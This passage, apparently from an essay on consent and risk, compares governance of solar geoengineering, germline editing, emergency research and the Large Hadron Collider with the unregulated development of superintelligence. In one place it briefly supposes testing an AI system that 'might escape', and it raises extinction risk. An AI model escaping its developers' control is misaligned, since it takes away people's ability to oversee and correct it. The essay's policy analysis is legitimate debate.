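Biermann, Oomen and colleagues make the best-known case for forbidding a technology because governing it fairly is impossible, in *Solar geoengineering* (2022). They argue that fair decisions would require control by all countries, with a collective veto for the most vulnerable ones, because people who live on a few dollars a day have the least protection if the weather changes. They find no institution that could do this. The United Nations General Assembly cannot make binding decisions, and the five countries with a veto in the Security Council could block any action against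 themselves. Powerful countries would not accept one vote per country, and no alternative has general support. They conclude that solar geoengineering cannot be governed fairly in the current international system, and that governments should therefore agree not to use it.

This is the restraint reply turned into a policy. Opponents of geoengineering claim that authorization is impossible, while Horton and colleagues, who are more open to the technology, say it might be possible. In the AI debate, the claim of impossibility usually comes from people who want to go ahead. Biermann and colleagues mention a proponent of geoengineering who counts it as an advantage that countries could deploy the technology "without broad international cooperation". That is close to the race argument, but it is a claim about practicality and does not treat the lack of agreement as permission.

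Biermann and colleagues argue that even if the world is too divided to govern geoengineering, a coalition of willing governments could start a non-use agreement that binds only its members. They hope the coalition's disapproval would discourage researchers and funders elsewhere. That may work while the technology needs public money and respectable scientists, but it would not stop a determined government. They also warn that a few countries could act alone because the method is cheap. A non-use agreement for superintelligence would have the same weakness unless the United States and China joined.

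Under the proposal, governments would not fund development, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents, or deploy technology that others developed, and they would oppose accepting solar geoengineering as a policy option in international bodies. Parson, Buck and colleagues think this goes too far. In the abstract of *Toward an evidence-informed, responsible, and inclusive debate on solar geoengineering* (2024), they argue that rejecting research and consultation in advance would deprive future policy-makers of knowledge and capability. They would rather treat the risks of research and deployment separately and include more countries in the discussion.

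Their criticism is strongest where the proposal restricts discussion, because people cannot authorize or refuse something that their governments decline to discuss. It is weaker where the proposal restricts experiments, if each experiment makes deployment more likely. The dispute about AI research is similar, but small releases of particles have a negligible effect on the climate, so they are much less directly dangerous than testing an AI system that might escape.

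Supporters of a ban also have to explain whom they speak for. In Legal Planet's *Should There Be a 'Non-Use' Agreement on Solar Geoengineering?* (2023), a signatory who had worked on the subject for a decade worried that the call might appear to use the victims of climate injustice to support its case, as he thought both sides had done. Some of the governments concerned have since stated their own positions. The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Precaution Means Non-Use* (2026), an advocates' reply to a working paper by the UN's environment programme, reports that African environment ministers have called for a non-use mechanism and that Pacific island states helped to block a permissive resolution at the United Nations Environment Assembly.

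The UN paper, published in May 2026, concluded that solar geoengineering is not a viable response to climate change but recommended more research with inclusive participation. The advocates answered that "participation is not consent", because people who are consulted can still be ignored. The same objection applies to the community forums and public input that AI companies have organized. The advocates also cite a 2025 opinion in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights reversed the burden of proof in environmental matters. They infer that developers must show that the technology is safe and governable, as Häggström asks of AI companies. The opinion concerned governments' duties on climate change, so applying it to geoengineering is the advocates' own interpretation, and nobody has tested whether it applies to AI.

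Governments have not agreed on a default for climate engineering. In 2010 the parties to the UN biodiversity convention adopted a non-binding moratorium on most of it, but the United States is not a party. *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire* (Church, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Council of the European Union called for a moratorium on deployment to strengthen the 2010 one. Mexico announced a ban on experiments after an American company, Make Sunsets, released balloons of sulphur dioxide there. Britain opposes deployment but is funding five small outdoor experiments. *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, from the British Parliament's research office, POST, reports that there is still no dedicated, binding international framework.

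While governments argue over solar geoengineering, the Israeli-American company Stardust Solutions has raised $60 million in private money. The climate expert Cynthia Scharf, quoted by LatestLY, worries that such money is "not accountable to anyone". *Derrière les portes closes, la politique de géo-ingénierie solaire se déplace* (Hiar, September 2026) reported that, according to Scharf and another former insider, American and European policy-makers were privately more open to the technology than they would admit. Biermann and colleagues had warned that research could gain momentum before anybody had agreed to use the results.

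A role-playing exercise at Queen Mary University of London suggests how negotiations over cooling the Earth might go. GSMinfo's *Вчені змоделювали, що буде, якщо людство спробує охолодити Землю* reports that academics, soldiers and former officials played the American and Chinese governments and other groups. Neither government accepted rules that might restrict its own research or help its rival. Each suspected the other of a secret programme, partly without reason, and the exercise ended without an agreement. The organisers stress that it was not a prediction. The players behaved as we would expect from the models of the assurance game in which neither side can check on the other.

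### Comparing the defaults

The table sets these cases beside the present arrangement for superintelligence.

| Field | What may happen without consent | Who bears the risk | Who gains | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency research | Nothing, apart from studies that meet strict conditions | Patients in danger of death | Possibly the same patients, and later ones | Survivors can withdraw, but some harm is permanent |
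| Germline editing | Laboratory research, but no pregnancies in most countries | The child and its descendants | The parents, and perhaps the child | Hard once the child has children |
| Solar geoengineering | Some research, with no binding worldwide rule on deployment | Everyone, unequally | Regions that benefit from cooling, and contractors | Mostly, but a sudden stop would cause rapid warming |
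| Superintelligence | Development, unless a law forbids it | Everyone | Developers first, and perhaps everyone | Not after an extinction |

Medicine has the only settled exception that lets people impose a serious risk without consent, and it seems to depend on benefit to the person exposed. The treatment that endangers an unconscious patient may also save him. He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment lacked this justification because it exposed the twins to risk to prevent an infection they were unlikely to get. Superintelligence falls between these cases because it might cure a healthy person's future illnesses, but she does not need it now and could wait for a safer version.

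Urgency supports an exception to consent only when waiting would defeat the purpose of acting. When a patient's heart stops, the doctor has to act quickly and did not choose the deadline. In the climate debate, some early proposals imagined governments acting quickly in an emergency, but Horton and colleagues report that researchers have moved towards a slow increase in intervention over many years. The AI companies largely set their own deadline, though people with a terminal illness face a real one.

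Rules are stricter when an action could irreversibly affect others, which is why the 2015 summit treated embryos differently from blood cells. Private profit also makes rules stricter, or at least makes people less willing to trust those who want to go ahead. Horton and colleagues expected solar geoengineering to offer less private profit than other responses to climate change. AI developers stand to gain far more, so outsiders have more reason to check their estimates of the risk.

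AI also differs from all of these cases in ways that favour its developers. It might add a great deal to human welfare, whereas geoengineering could at best offset some of the harm from warming. A rule as strict as the one for germline editing would be excessive for weaker AI systems, whose mistakes people can survive.

These fields also take consent unusually seriously, and a case from physics supports the objectors better. Before the Large Hadron Collider started near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that it might create a black hole or a strange form of matter that would destroy the Earth. Nobody asked the world for permission. CERN, the European organization that runs the collider, published safety reviews and went ahead, and courts declined to stop it. An alleged risk of extinction was therefore taken on the authority of experts and the governments that paid for the machine.

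CERN's physicists had an argument for the Large Hadron Collider's safety that outsiders could check without trusting CERN's intentions. Cosmic rays have struck the Earth, the Sun and other stars for billions of years, at higher energies and in far greater numbers than the collider could match, and these bodies are still there. The claimed risk was therefore extremely small. AI developers have no comparable evidence about superintelligence.
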